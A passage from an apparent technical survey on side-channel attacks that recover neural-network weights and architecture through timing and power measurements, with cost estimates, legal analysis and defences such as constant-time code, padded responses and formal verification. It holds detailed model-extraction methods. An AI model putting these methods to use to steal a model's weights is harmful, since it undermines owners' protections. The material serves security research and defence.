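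Gupta and colleagues attacked NVDLA, an open-source accelerator design from Nvidia. They had physical access and recorded power and timing. They used a small version of the chip that runs up to eight filters at once, so a layer with 20 filters takes three rounds, of 8, 8 and 4. The duration shows that there were three rounds, which means between 17 and 24 filters. The strength of the power signal in the last round then shows that it ran four filters, for a total of 20. Duration also reveals a filter's size, because a larger filter takes more steps.

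They recovered the layer settings of LeNet with over 95% accuracy, but did not try to recover the weights. According to Gupta and colleagues, a 2025 attack on Google's Edge TPU also recovered only the architecture, and took about three hours per layer.

DNN Latency Sequencing, by Park and colleagues, reports the most detailed results. The researchers control the operating system, which lets them time nearly every instruction. A program calls different functions for different types of layer and repeats its loops more often for larger layers, so the sequence of instruction times reveals the layers' types and sizes. The researchers trained their method on 300 random networks and tested it on 100 others.

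The attack correctly identified an average of 93.6% to 97.3% of a network's layers and settings, depending on the software library. These figures are not the share of networks it recovered perfectly. It always found the right number of layers, but it was much less reliable for pooling layers, which shrink an image by keeping only the largest value in each small window. It found the window's size in 71% of cases with one library and 58% with another.

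One wrong setting can prevent the attacker from recovering the weights. An attacker who mistakes a 5 by 5 filter for a 3 by 3 one would look for nine weights instead of 25, and the equations for those weights would not fit the measurements.

### Fitting the recovered layers together

Once the attacker knows the architecture, they can look for the weights, for example by finding the inputs at which neurons switch on and off. The recovered layers must then work when combined.

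The attacker doesn't need to recover the neurons in their original order. Suppose two neurons have activations 2 and 5, and the next neuron multiplies them by 3 and −1, which gives 6 − 5 = 1. If the copy swaps the two neurons, the attacker recovers the next neuron's weights as −1 and 3, and the sum is still 1. An unknown positive scale factor is also harmless, because the next neuron's recovered weights compensate for it.

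By contrast, no weight in the next layer can correct a wrong sign. If a neuron's sum is 3, the original passes on 3, but a copy with all its signs reversed has a sum of −3 and passes on zero. If the original's sum is −3, it passes on zero and the copy passes on 3.

Coqueret and colleagues built a complete attack around this problem. They held an electromagnetic probe near a microcontroller and used the signal to tell whether each ReLU neuron was on or off. By comparing neurons within a layer, they reduced the possible sign combinations for 256 neurons from 2²⁵⁶ to two. If they chose the wrong one, the equations for the next layer did not fit, so they switched to the other.

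The software they attacked computes ReLU in constant time, so timing would not have given them this signal. However, the rest of their method needs only the on-or-off information, so it would work equally well if running times provided it.

Their largest target had 1.7 million weights and classified small colour photographs. The attack took about 67 million queries, or 39 per weight, and the copy agreed with the original on 93.2% of test images. The query count assumes that one measurement always shows a neuron's state correctly, but a single measurement was right only 85.9% of the time. A majority vote over 13 measurements raised this above 99.9%. With 13 measurements per query, the attack would take about 870 million runs.

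In a network with four hidden layers and 64-bit numbers, the largest weight error grew from layer to layer, from 2⁻³⁸ in the first to 2⁻²⁷ in the fourth, a factor of nearly 3,000. When the researchers supplied the correct values of the earlier layers, the error in the layers after the first stayed at around 2⁻⁴². In the last layer, which has no ReLU to observe, the largest error was about 4, but the copy still agreed with the original on 97.2% of test images. Part of the last layer's error may be harmless, since many different last layers predict the same classes.

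### Repairing the copy by training

A copied network can work well even if many of its weights are wrong. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* reports on a simulated power attack with no measurement noise. The smallest target had eight layers and about 550,000 weights. Matching its accuracy took 5,000 measured runs, while an exact copy of even a simple network can take more than 150,000. Wrong weights don't always change a layer's output. If the correct sum is −2 and the copy's is −1.5, ReLU turns both into zero. Rounding also removes many small differences.

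Even approximate copies became much harder to make as networks got deeper. VGG-11, with 11 layers and 9.7 million weights, took 20,000 runs. ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights (about 11 million) but 21 layers, and 200,000 runs were not enough. Analyzing those runs alone cost over $5,000 in computing. With realistic noise, the attack failed at the first layer even after more than 12 million runs. A power recording contains far more detail than a running time, so a timing attack would probably have at least as much trouble with depth.

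An attacker who recovers only the first few layers can keep them and train the rest on labelled examples. In the same simulations, each additional recovered layer generally reduced the number of examples needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original model's accuracy.

Biswas and colleagues tested a similar repair. They held the recovered neurons' weights fixed and trained the remaining weights on labels from the original network. On small artificial networks, the copies agreed with the original on 98.9% to 99.9% of new inputs. For two networks that classify photographs, the copies agreed on only 56% and 58%, though this was better than training a copy from scratch. Their recovery step used the original's internal values and weights, which a real attacker would not have.

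They warn that matching predictions do not prove that an attacker has recovered the weights. After enough training, a copy may agree with the original whether or not the leaked information helped. A fair test compares the copy with one trained on the same labels without the leak. Coqueret and colleagues made this comparison for a small network with 5,234 weights. Their attack reached 88.4% fidelity, while training on the answers to the same queries reached 21.1%. However, the queries were random noise, and an attacker with real photographs would have done better by training.

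Computer Architecture Today argues that side-channel attackers should support this kind of training by looking for coarse facts, such as which weights are zero or negative, rather than exact weights. Timing attacks are best suited to finding such facts. But nobody appears to have measured how much a map of zeros obtained from timing improves a trained copy.

### How long a large network would take

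THOR, the attack on Intel's AMX unit, identified which of 64 weights were zero at a rate of 76.8 bits an hour. If that rate stayed the same, a million weights at one bit each would take 13,021 hours, or about 542 days. The table extends this estimate to larger networks, including OpenAI's GPT-3, under the same assumption.

| Target | Weights | One server | 1,000 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, 256 by 256 | 65,536 | 36 days | 51 minutes |
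| Small network | 1 million | 542 days | 13 hours |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 16 years | 6 days |
| Small language model | 1 billion | 1,490 years | 18 months |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 260,000 years | 260 years |

The rate might hold for a single neuron with more inputs. With perfectly precise timing, THOR's scoring method needs about 55 pairs of inputs per nonzero weight. Each pair tests all weights at once, so the total time rises roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

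It would probably not hold for a whole network, because many neurons share the same inputs, a larger computation warms up the AMX unit, and the attacker cannot directly set the inputs of later layers. The times in the table are therefore underestimates, unless someone finds a faster method.

Sending many queries to one server at once would not help, because they would compete with each other and keep the unit warm. Querying many servers would help, but Dizani and colleagues assume that the attacker runs a program on the victim's server, so the attacker would need a program on each one. The total server-hours would also stay the same. If access to a server costs $1 an hour, a map of the zeros costs about $13,000 for a million weights, $13 million for a billion and $2.3 billion for GPT-3, which is more than 20 times the estimated $100 million cost of training GPT-4.

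Stopping early is also less efficient. THOR's 60% accuracy after 5 minutes gives only about 0.03 bits per weight, or two bits in total, which is less information per minute than the full 50-minute attack yields.

An attacker could save much more time if most of the network were already public. Suppose a company downloads a published image classifier and retrains only its last layer, which has 512 inputs and 10 classes. Only those 5,120 weights are secret, and attacking them would take 67 hours at THOR's rate. The attacker could calculate the activations that reach this layer because they know all the earlier layers. They would still learn only which weights are zero, and an ordinary dense layer has almost no zero weights.

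Recovering the values of the weights from total running times would be even slower. The method of Coqueret and colleagues would take 67 million queries, each requiring a decision about a neuron's state. If an attacker made each decision from a 100-cycle gap in the total running time, a reliable decision would take 720,000 runs. The whole attack would then take 48 trillion runs, or about 1,500 years at a thousand runs a second.

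### Copying a model through its outputs

An attacker can avoid all of this by training a new model on the original's answers, a technique called distillation. Companies also use it legitimately to make cheaper versions of their own large models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect outputs, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

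The same number of requests would reveal very little through timing. In the earlier example, detecting a gap of 100 cycles takes 180,000 runs of each of two inputs. At that rate, 16 million requests would allow only about 44 comparisons, each of which might concern a single weight. By contrast, each answer from a language model can contain hundreds of words of usable training material.

Distillation gives the attacker some of the original model's abilities but not its weights, and the copy can behave differently on unusual inputs. A timing attack would be more attractive if the service returned very little, such as a yes or no, or if the attacker had no realistic inputs to train on. These conditions are more typical of a small sensor network than of a chatbot.

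### The intellectual-property argument

Papers on these attacks often present the leak as a threat to intellectual property. The argument has three premises:

1. Weights are expensive to make and cheap to copy.
2. Their commercial value depends on keeping them secret.
3. A timing attack needs only ordinary use of the network, so encryption and access control don't stop it.

The conclusion is that the leak defeats the owner's protection.

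The first premise is true of large models once someone has the file. A billion weights in BF16 take up 2 gigabytes, which anyone can copy in seconds, but extracting them through timing takes considerable effort. The networks that timing attacks have fully recovered are very small and easy to train from scratch. Gongye and colleagues recovered a digit classifier with about 42,000 parameters, which an ordinary computer can train in minutes from public data. The premise fits better for a small network trained on expensive data, such as a fitness tracker's classifier trained on heart recordings that doctors have labelled.

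The second premise is only partly true. Some companies publish their weights and earn money in other ways, such as running the model for customers. Distillation can reduce a model's value even if its weights stay secret. A model's value also declines with time. An attack that takes 18 months to map the zeros in a language model would probably finish after the owner had replaced the model.

The third premise is right about encryption, but access control helps more than the premise implies. An attack that takes millions of queries is much harder if each account can make only a thousand a day. The two attacks that recovered full weight values also needed layer times or a power recording, which ordinary use does not provide.

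Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would still depend on a fourth, that timing reveals enough of the weights, soon enough, to justify the effort and expense. No published attack has shown this for a commercial model in a data centre. The fourth premise is more plausible for small devices with slow software arithmetic, but an attacker with physical access to the device can often measure its power use instead.

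One possible motive is to avoid fees. Duddu and colleagues note that a client who pays for each query could stop paying once they had a copy. But the attack also requires queries. If a service charges a tenth of a cent for each one, the roughly 200 million needed for the digit classifier would cost $200,000, so the attacker would save money only if they planned to use the copy more than 200 million times.

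An attacker may also copy a model to fool the original. An adversarial example is an input with small changes that make a network give a wrong answer. Examples designed on a similar network often work on the target too, so the copy need not be perfect. Park and colleagues recovered only the architecture of a LeNet classifier, and 57.8% of the adversarial examples they made with it fooled the original, compared with 34% for the best of four well-known architectures. For a second network, VGG-7, the figures were 83.4% and 46%. The researchers used the same public image set for training and testing, so a real attacker would also need similar data.

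Adversarial examples fool the original network more often when they are made with a copy that includes the weights. Coqueret and colleagues used their copy of the network with 1.7 million weights to make adversarial examples that fooled the original 90% to 98% of the time, depending on the method. A partial leak can therefore harm the owner's customers, for instance by helping someone get past a malware filter, even if nobody uses it to build a competing product.

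### Reverse engineering and trade-secret law

Companies that keep their weights private can treat them as trade secrets. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that has economic value because it is secret, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The Act forbids acquiring such information by improper means, including misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy and "espionage through electronic or other means". It expressly excludes reverse engineering from improper means.

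The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, takes a similar approach. It allows people to learn a secret by observing, studying, taking apart or testing a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, unless they have a valid legal duty, for example under a contract, to limit what they acquire.

Someone who buys a fitness tracker and times its network therefore has a fairly strong claim to be reverse engineering, especially if they never agreed to any restrictions. A cloud service's client has a weaker claim because they do not possess the product, and the terms of service may forbid attempts to extract the model. Opening accounts under false names could count as misrepresentation. Secretly timing another customer's network on a shared server looks more like electronic espionage than product testing.

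No court appears to have ruled on weights extracted through timing. An American case suggests that measuring from outside can be improper even without a break-in. In 1970 a federal appeals court, applying Texas law, ruled against photographers who had taken pictures of an unfinished DuPont chemical plant from an aeroplane, although they had not trespassed. The court did not expect DuPont to build a roof over the site. However, a company that ignored a published timing leak with an inexpensive fix might find it harder to show that it had taken reasonable measures to protect its secret.

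## Preventing the leak and checking that a design is free of it

Some defences make a network's running time the same for every set of weights. Others let it vary and hide the variation, which usually adds less overhead but stops only some attackers.

### Fixed schedules

An accelerator that performs every multiplication, and takes the same number of cycles for each, leaks no information through skipped zeros. However, it loses the time that skipping would have saved. If skipping lets a chip run a pruned network five times as fast as a dense one, this defense removes the whole speedup.

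Asher and colleagues, who used response times to infer private facts about people, estimate that removing zero-skipping from Intel's AMX unit would raise the energy per operation by up to 25% and double the running time. The energy figure compares multiplications of all zeros with multiplications of all ones, so the increase would be smaller for a real network, which has a mixture of values. The doubled time looks too high, because Dizani and colleagues, from the same laboratory, found that tiles without zeros took only 39% longer than tiles of all zeros. AMX's timing differences also probably come from power management, in which case Intel has no zero-skipping to remove.

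An owner can keep part of the speedup by pruning in a regular pattern that always saves the same amount of time, such as Nvidia's two zeros in every four weights.

Another compromise is a chip that skips zeros for public networks but not for secret ones. *SESAME* (Banerjee, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2020) describes such an accelerator for cloud customers who share a chip. Its instruction set includes a constant-time matrix multiplication that turns off all data-dependent shortcuts, and the compiler uses it for data a customer has marked as private. The prototype's 8-bit multipliers already took a fixed time, so the researchers never had to use this instruction or measure how much it slows the chip. The slowdowns they did measure, between 3% and 35%, come from other protections, such as encryption and disguised memory traffic.

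Recent Intel and Arm processors also offer constant-time instructions, called DOIT and DIT, according to *SoK: A Systems Perspective on Compound AI Threats and Countermeasures* by Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues. The survey recommends turning off sparse computation whenever the data are secret.

### Disguised memory traffic

Fixed multiplication times do not help if the chip loads compressed weights, because the loading time then depends on the number of nonzero weights. Memory traffic can also reveal the architecture. *Preventing Neural Network Model Exfiltration in Machine Learning Hardware Accelerators* (Isakov, Bu and colleagues, 2018) was among the first papers to propose timing countermeasures for accelerators. It also proposed a way of obscuring the weights that uses less power than encryption.

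*Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues, 2019) describes timing countermeasures in which the chip either loads weights early, if it has room to store them, or makes fake memory accesses when the connection to memory would otherwise be idle. An ordinary network needs the same data in the same order on every run, so the compiler can schedule the real and fake accesses in advance.

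The survey adds that timing should reveal nothing about a network if the accelerator does not exploit zeros and performs a fixed sequence of computations. Sparse accelerators do exploit zeros, so the countermeasures help hide the architecture on a dense chip but do not make zero-skipping safe.

Banerjee and colleagues built a similar defence into their accelerator, which sends data in bursts of equal size at regular intervals and fills the gaps with fake requests. A classifier found the boundaries between VGG16's layers with no false alarms when the defence was absent, but only about one in 9,000 of the boundaries it reported was real when the defence was present. But if the chip stores weights in compressed form, a network with fewer nonzero weights would still finish loading sooner, unless the chip also fixed the total number of bursts.

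### Holding each response until the worst-case time

A service can let the chip skip zeros and then hold every response until a fixed time has passed. Asher and colleagues set this time to match the slowest request. In tests with hospital records on three kinds of hardware, the average slowdown was 7.24%. The defence uses little extra energy because the hardware is idle while the response is held.

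This figure applies to hiding differences between inputs to one network. Hiding the weights can require a much longer delay. Suppose a chip takes between 10,000 and 75,000 cycles depending on how many weights are nonzero, and the owner's pruned network never takes more than 20,000. If the service holds every response until 20,000 cycles, the attacker can tell that the network is heavily pruned. To hide this too, the service must hold every response until 75,000 cycles, and pruning no longer saves any time. Many owners could accept the 20,000-cycle wait, since it reveals only that one number, however many queries the attacker makes.

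Holding responses can fail when requests queue. Suppose a server handles one request at a time and holds each response until 10 milliseconds after the request arrived. An attacker sends two identical requests together. If each takes 6 milliseconds, the second response is ready after 12, and if each takes 7, it is ready after 14. Both times exceed 10 milliseconds, so the server doesn't hold the second response and the attacker sees the difference. To prevent this, the server must wait until the 10 milliseconds are over before starting the next request, so it can handle fewer requests.

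The defence also gives no protection against attacks that don't rely on response times. In GATEBLEED, for example, the attacker's program runs on the same core and times its own matrix multiplications.

### Rounding times

A variant with less overhead releases responses only at certain times, such as every full millisecond. If there are k possible response times, one response reveals at most log₂(k) bits. For example, if all runs take between 7.2 and 9.9 milliseconds, the responses arrive after 8, 9 or 10 milliseconds, and each reveals at most about 1.58 bits. In Banerjee and colleagues' version, the chip's scheduler runs each customer's network in fixed time slices, which hides the exact finishing time.

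The limit applies to each query, so n queries can reveal up to n × log₂(k) bits. Even with two levels (k = 2), a million queries could in principle reveal a million bits. The search for a crossing input, where a neuron switches on or off, needs only one bit per run.

Rounding response times works best on a machine with little timing noise. If the server rounds them up to multiples of 20,000 cycles, a 100-cycle difference in run time changes the response time only if the run ends within 100 cycles of a boundary, which happens for about one input in 200. An attacker might still be able to add work to a request until the run ends near a boundary.

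Rounding helps much less on a noisy machine. Suppose a run takes 105,000 cycles plus a random delay between 0 and 20,000, so that 25% of runs end after the boundary at 120,000. A weight that adds 100 cycles raises this to 25.5%. By the noise formula, an attacker needs about 135,000 runs of each input to detect the change at three standard errors. Without rounding, they would need 60,000, so rounding makes the attack only 2.25 times as long.

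### Random delays and query limits

Dizani and colleagues consider random delays more suitable than constant-time programming for AI services, which need to be fast. But doubling the noise only quadruples the number of runs an attacker needs. With a timing gap of 100 cycles, increasing the noise's standard deviation from 10,000 to 20,000 cycles raises the number of runs needed for each input from 180,000 to 720,000.

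Larger delays can still be worthwhile. To make the attack take a thousand times as long, the service needs delays with a standard deviation of about 316,000 cycles. Delays chosen uniformly at random between zero and 1.1 million cycles would do this, adding 0.27 milliseconds on average on a 2 GHz processor, which few users would notice. At a thousand runs a second, one comparison would take four days instead of six minutes. But an attacker would still need only 4,500 runs of each input to detect a gap of 20,000 cycles.

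*A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* reports a successful attack on random delays. The researchers added delays to three activation functions on an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller, which made the functions indistinguishable by eye in the recorded times. The delays had a standard deviation of about 4.5 microseconds, and the functions' average times were 10.0, 12.4 and 14.5 microseconds. An attacker who had timed each function 10,000 times beforehand could still identify an unknown one after about 2,000 measurements. The noise formula suggests that fewer would be enough, since about 63 runs of each function separate the first two averages by three standard errors. This attack identified the function, not the weights, but averaging removes random delays in the same way in both cases.

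Query limits make random delays more effective. If each account can send a thousand queries a day, one comparison with a gap of 100 cycles takes one account almost a year, even without added delays. An attacker with 24,000 accounts, the number Anthropic linked to the copying of its Claude models, could make about 67 comparisons a day. Services can also look for suspicious queries, such as long series in which almost all inputs are zero. Isakov and colleagues describe a detector called PRADA, which in its developers' tests caught every attempt to copy a network through its outputs. They note that attackers could evade it by mixing in ordinary queries, which would slow the attack.

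### Controlling power states and clock speed

The THOR attack, by Dizani and colleagues, depends on AMX being in a low-power state. They therefore propose keeping the unit warm, either at all times or whenever a program runs inside Intel's SGX. Intel could do this with a microcode update, or software could do it by using the unit regularly. Keeping the unit warm increased power use by 2.59% to 12.33%, depending on the depth of the sleep state it replaced. Programs run slightly faster because they no longer wait for the unit to wake up. Keeping it warm at all times should also stop attacks that rely on its wake-up delays, such as GATEBLEED.

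Dizani and colleagues warn that the extra power use may make the processor reach its power limit more easily and slow down. Near that limit, the clock speed can depend on the numbers being multiplied, so the defence could strengthen a different leak.

Capping the clock prevents this second leak. In the earlier example of a GPU with a power limit, a 1.1 GHz cap makes multiplying random numbers 10% slower and multiplying zeros 27% slower. A cap does not prevent leaks from zero-skipping or wake-up delays, because these change the number of cycles.

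### Why hidden outputs and enclaves do not help

Many services protect their networks by rounding confidence scores, adding noise to them, or returning only a label. These measures change the response after the chip has finished its multiplications, so they do not affect how long the multiplications took. They do block attacks that need outputs as well as timing, such as the one by Gongye and colleagues, who used outputs to find the signs of the weights.

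A trusted execution environment such as SGX doesn't change the timing either, because the multiplications still run on the same circuits. Dizani and colleagues point out that the same is true of designs that keep only part of the computation inside the protected area and send the matrix multiplications to ordinary hardware.

Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues report that some trusted execution environments turn off performance counters while a protected program runs, which removes a source of precise measurements for other programs on the machine. A remote client can still time the response with its own clock.

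Homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on encrypted numbers, could hide the weights from the chip, but only if the model's owner encrypted them. Many systems encrypt only the user's input, which Banerjee and colleagues point out does not hide the model. Isakov and colleagues put the slowdown from homomorphic encryption at 100 to 1,000 times, which is too much for most services.

### Constant-time software

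On small processors without floating-point circuits, software can remove the leak. Maji and colleagues recovered weights from three such processors and also wrote constant-time replacements for the two operations they had exploited, multiplication and ReLU.

Floating-point multiplication in software takes a varying amount of time because the program has to adjust the exponent and mantissa of every result. The replacement format gives all the weights in a layer the same exponent. For example, the weights 1.75 × 2⁰, −1.32 × 2⁻¹ and 1 × 2⁻² become 1.75, −0.66 and 0.25, which the processor stores as integers with a common scale. Each weight takes three bytes instead of four, but small weights lose precision. A weight a thousand times smaller than the largest loses about ten bits.

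The new ReLU avoids a branch by using the number's sign bit. For an 8-bit number p, it calculates

out = NOT(p >> 7) AND p

where p >> 7 fills all eight bits with copies of the sign bit. For p = 123, or 01111011 in binary, the shift gives 00000000, NOT turns this into 11111111, and AND leaves 123 unchanged. For p = −123, or 10000101, the shift gives 11111111, NOT turns this into 00000000, and the result is zero. The processor carries out the same three steps in both cases.

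The researchers timed 25 multiplications with their additions, about as many as a neuron with 25 inputs needs.

| Processor | Ordinary floating point, in cycles | Constant-time version, in cycles |
|---|---|---|
| ATmega328P | 6,828 | 8,541 |
| ARM Cortex-M0+ | 8,406 | 2,258 |
| RISC-V | 7,530 | 209 |

On the ATmega328P, which can multiply only 8-bit numbers in hardware, the defence takes 25% more time than the code it replaces. On the other two processors, it is much faster than that code because they multiply 32-bit integers in one cycle. Owners of such processors have little reason to keep the leaky version unless the network needs the full precision of floating point.

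### Constant-time activation functions

Functions such as sigmoid and tanh are harder to protect because standard software calculates exponentials, and the time this takes depends on the input. The 2026 method for activation functions on microcontrollers replaces tanh with a ratio of two polynomials:

tanh(x) ≈ x · P(x²)/Q(x²)

This always takes the same additions and multiplications, plus one division. Sigmoid equals ½ + ½ tanh(x/2), so the same formula can be used to compute it. The researchers derive GELU and Swish, two functions common in recent networks, in a similar way.

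The formula becomes inaccurate for large inputs, so beyond about ±4.97 the program uses 1 or −1 instead. An ordinary program would branch here and leak which side of the boundary the input was on. The protected program prepares both results and selects one with a bit mask, much like the ReLU of Maji and colleagues.

On the Cortex-M4, protected versions of ReLU, sigmoid and tanh all took 88 cycles for every input tested. With GELU and Swish included, all five functions took 108 cycles. The largest error was about 0.0001 for tanh and 0.001 for Swish. In the three-function test, protection sped up sigmoid from about 221 cycles and tanh from about 403, but slowed ReLU from 12 cycles to 88.

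ReLU became slower because the researchers wanted to hide which activation function a network uses as well as its weights. They added unnecessary arithmetic until ReLU took as long as the other functions. The original 12-cycle ReLU already took the same time for every input, because the compiler had translated it without a branch, so an owner who wants to hide only the weights could keep that version.

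This protection depends on the compiler. The researchers inspected the machine code for each function, but warn that some whole-program optimizations can bring branches back. They tested only separate functions, so other parts of a network could still leak.

### Constant time and power measurement

Constant-time code keeps an operation's duration constant, but the energy it uses still depends on how many bits change between 0 and 1. Maji and colleagues demonstrated this on their own defence by measuring the ATmega328P's power use during constant-time multiplications and comparing it with predictions for each possible weight. They recovered the weight's sign from the upper byte of the product and its magnitude from the lower byte.

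The protected ReLU still leaks through its power consumption. Its mask is all ones for a positive number and all zeros for a negative one, and writing eight ones uses a different amount of energy from writing eight zeros. A statistical test could tell the two cases apart after a little more than 25 measurements. An attacker who holds the device can therefore still look for crossing inputs by measuring power, but a remote client cannot.

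### Testing with two sets of weights

To test a finished chip for parameter-dependent timing, an engineer loads one set of weights, times many runs on a fixed input, and repeats this with a second set of the same shape. If m₁ and m₂ are the average times, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations, and n the number of runs for each set, the test calculates

t = (m₁ − m₂)/√(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

A value above 4.5 or below −4.5 is commonly treated as a leak, a rule Maji and colleagues used for their power measurements. Noise alone almost never produces such a value. As in an attack, the engineer should alternate between the two sets and start each run with the chip in the same state.

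A chip can pass this test and still leak. With a standard deviation of 10,000 cycles and a true gap of 100 cycles, t would be around 0.7 after 10,000 runs of each set. Reaching 4.5 would take about 405,000 runs of each set. A test report should therefore state the smallest gap the test could have detected.

The choice of weights matters just as much. Two sets of random floating-point weights contain almost no zeros, so a chip that skips zeros would take the same time for both. Comparing a dense set with a heavily pruned one would expose the leak, but an engineer would know to choose that pair only if they already suspected zero-skipping. Nobody can test every pair, since even four 8-bit weights have 4.3 billion possible combinations.

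### Comparing two copies of a design

A formal proof covers every combination of weights and inputs at once. The engineer gives two copies of the chip's design to a program called a model checker. Both copies start in the same state and receive the same inputs, but their weights can differ. The model checker treats the weights and inputs as unknowns and searches for values that make one copy finish before the other. If it proves that no such values exist, the design meets the definition of weight-independent timing.

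For example, a small unit might have four multipliers that work at the same time, each with its own 8-bit weight. A multiplier takes one cycle if its weight or input is zero and four cycles otherwise. The unit turns on a "done" signal in the cycle after its last multiplier finishes. The property to prove is that the two "done" signals are equal in every cycle.

The model checker finds a counterexample in which all four inputs are 1, copy A has the weights 5, 0, 0 and 0, and all four of copy B's weights are 0.

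| Cycle | Multipliers working in A | "Done" in A | Multipliers working in B | "Done" in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Off | 4 | Off |
| 2 | 1 | Off | 0 | On |
| 3 | 1 | Off | 0 | On |
| 4 | 1 | Off | 0 | On |
| 5 | 0 | On | 0 | On |

The property fails in cycle 2. Random tests would probably have missed the failure. If all inputs are nonzero and every weight value is equally likely, all four weights are zero only once in 4.3 billion cases, and in every other case the unit takes the full four cycles.

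Suppose the engineer changes the design so that every multiplication takes four cycles. A counter now starts at 4 and goes down by one each cycle, and "done" turns on when it reaches zero. The proof only has to show that both counters start at 4 and that if they are equal in one cycle, they are equal in the next. The "done" signals therefore always match, however long the unit runs. Deutschmann and colleagues use this kind of inductive argument, so they do not have to follow a long computation cycle by cycle.

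A third design skips a multiplication only if the input is zero. It passes the check because both copies receive the same inputs, but it can still leak in a network, since a later layer's inputs depend on earlier weights. Engineers therefore have to check the whole network's computation or prove the stricter property, data-obliviousness, by letting the inputs as well as the weights differ between the copies.

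### Following the weights to the "done" signal

Information-flow tracking needs only one copy of the design. The engineer adds a bit to every signal to record whether a secret can affect it, and marks the weights as secret. The marks then spread through the circuit. If one input of an AND gate is secret and the other is a public 1, the output is secret. If the other input is a public 0, the output is 0 whatever the secret is, so it stays public.

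In the unit that skips zeros, the secret mark spreads from a weight to the circuit that checks whether it is zero, then to the counter that sets the delay to one cycle or four, and then to "done". In the version that always takes four cycles, the products are marked secret but the counter and "done" are not, so the design passes.

This method can raise false alarms. Suppose a chip handles zero weights in one circuit and nonzero weights in another, and both circuits take four cycles. The choice of circuit depends on the secret weight, so the mark may reach "done" even though the timing never changes. The two-copy check would correctly pass this chip.

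*RTL2MμPATH* (Hsiao, Nikoleris and colleagues, 2024) combines tracking with a model checker. The first of its two tools finds every path that an instruction can take through a processor, including how many cycles it spends at each step. An instruction with more than one path may leak. The second tool, SynthLC, marks one operand at a time as secret and checks whether it affects which path the instruction takes. In one example, a processor's multiplier takes one cycle if an operand is zero and four otherwise, the same times as in the four-multiplier unit.

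### What researchers have verified

Hsiao and colleagues applied the tools to CVA6, an open-source RISC-V processor core, and checked all 72 instructions of its main instruction set. They found 26 instructions whose operands can affect timing, including divisions, which take 1 to 66 cycles. Of the 94 leakage patterns that the tools reported, 14 included operands that do not matter.

The first tool checked 124,459 properties at an average of 4.43 minutes each, which would take more than a year if done one after another. About 16% of the checks for each instruction did not finish within the 30-minute limit, and in those cases the researchers treated the behaviour being checked as impossible. The results are therefore strong evidence about the core, but not a complete proof.

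Deutschmann and colleagues applied their method to several hardware accelerators and to processors, including BOOM, a complex out-of-order design. They found data-dependent timing in Ibex, a RISC-V core that other engineers had already verified extensively.

An AI accelerator is much larger than these cores. CVA6 has about 12,000 bits of storage in its registers, while a 256 by 256 grid with 8-bit weights needs 524,288 bits for the weights alone. But a dense grid is very regular, and its control signals are separate from its numbers. An engineer could probably prove the property for one processing element and the controller, then extend the proof to the whole grid. This would be harder for a sparse accelerator, where the numbers influence the control signals.

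As of December 2026, there appears to be no published proof that a complete commercial AI accelerator, including its memory system, is free of parameter-dependent timing. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, tested access control rather than timing in Nvidia's open-source NVDLA accelerator. They used language models to plan and write tests for one module, which passes configuration requests to other parts of the chip. The module forwarded 30 of 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had permission, and the other request had an invalid address.

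Even a complete proof that a design takes a fixed number of cycles would not show that it takes a fixed amount of time, because clock speed can change near a power limit and drivers and other software can add delays. Engineers therefore still need to time the finished chip with different sets of weights.
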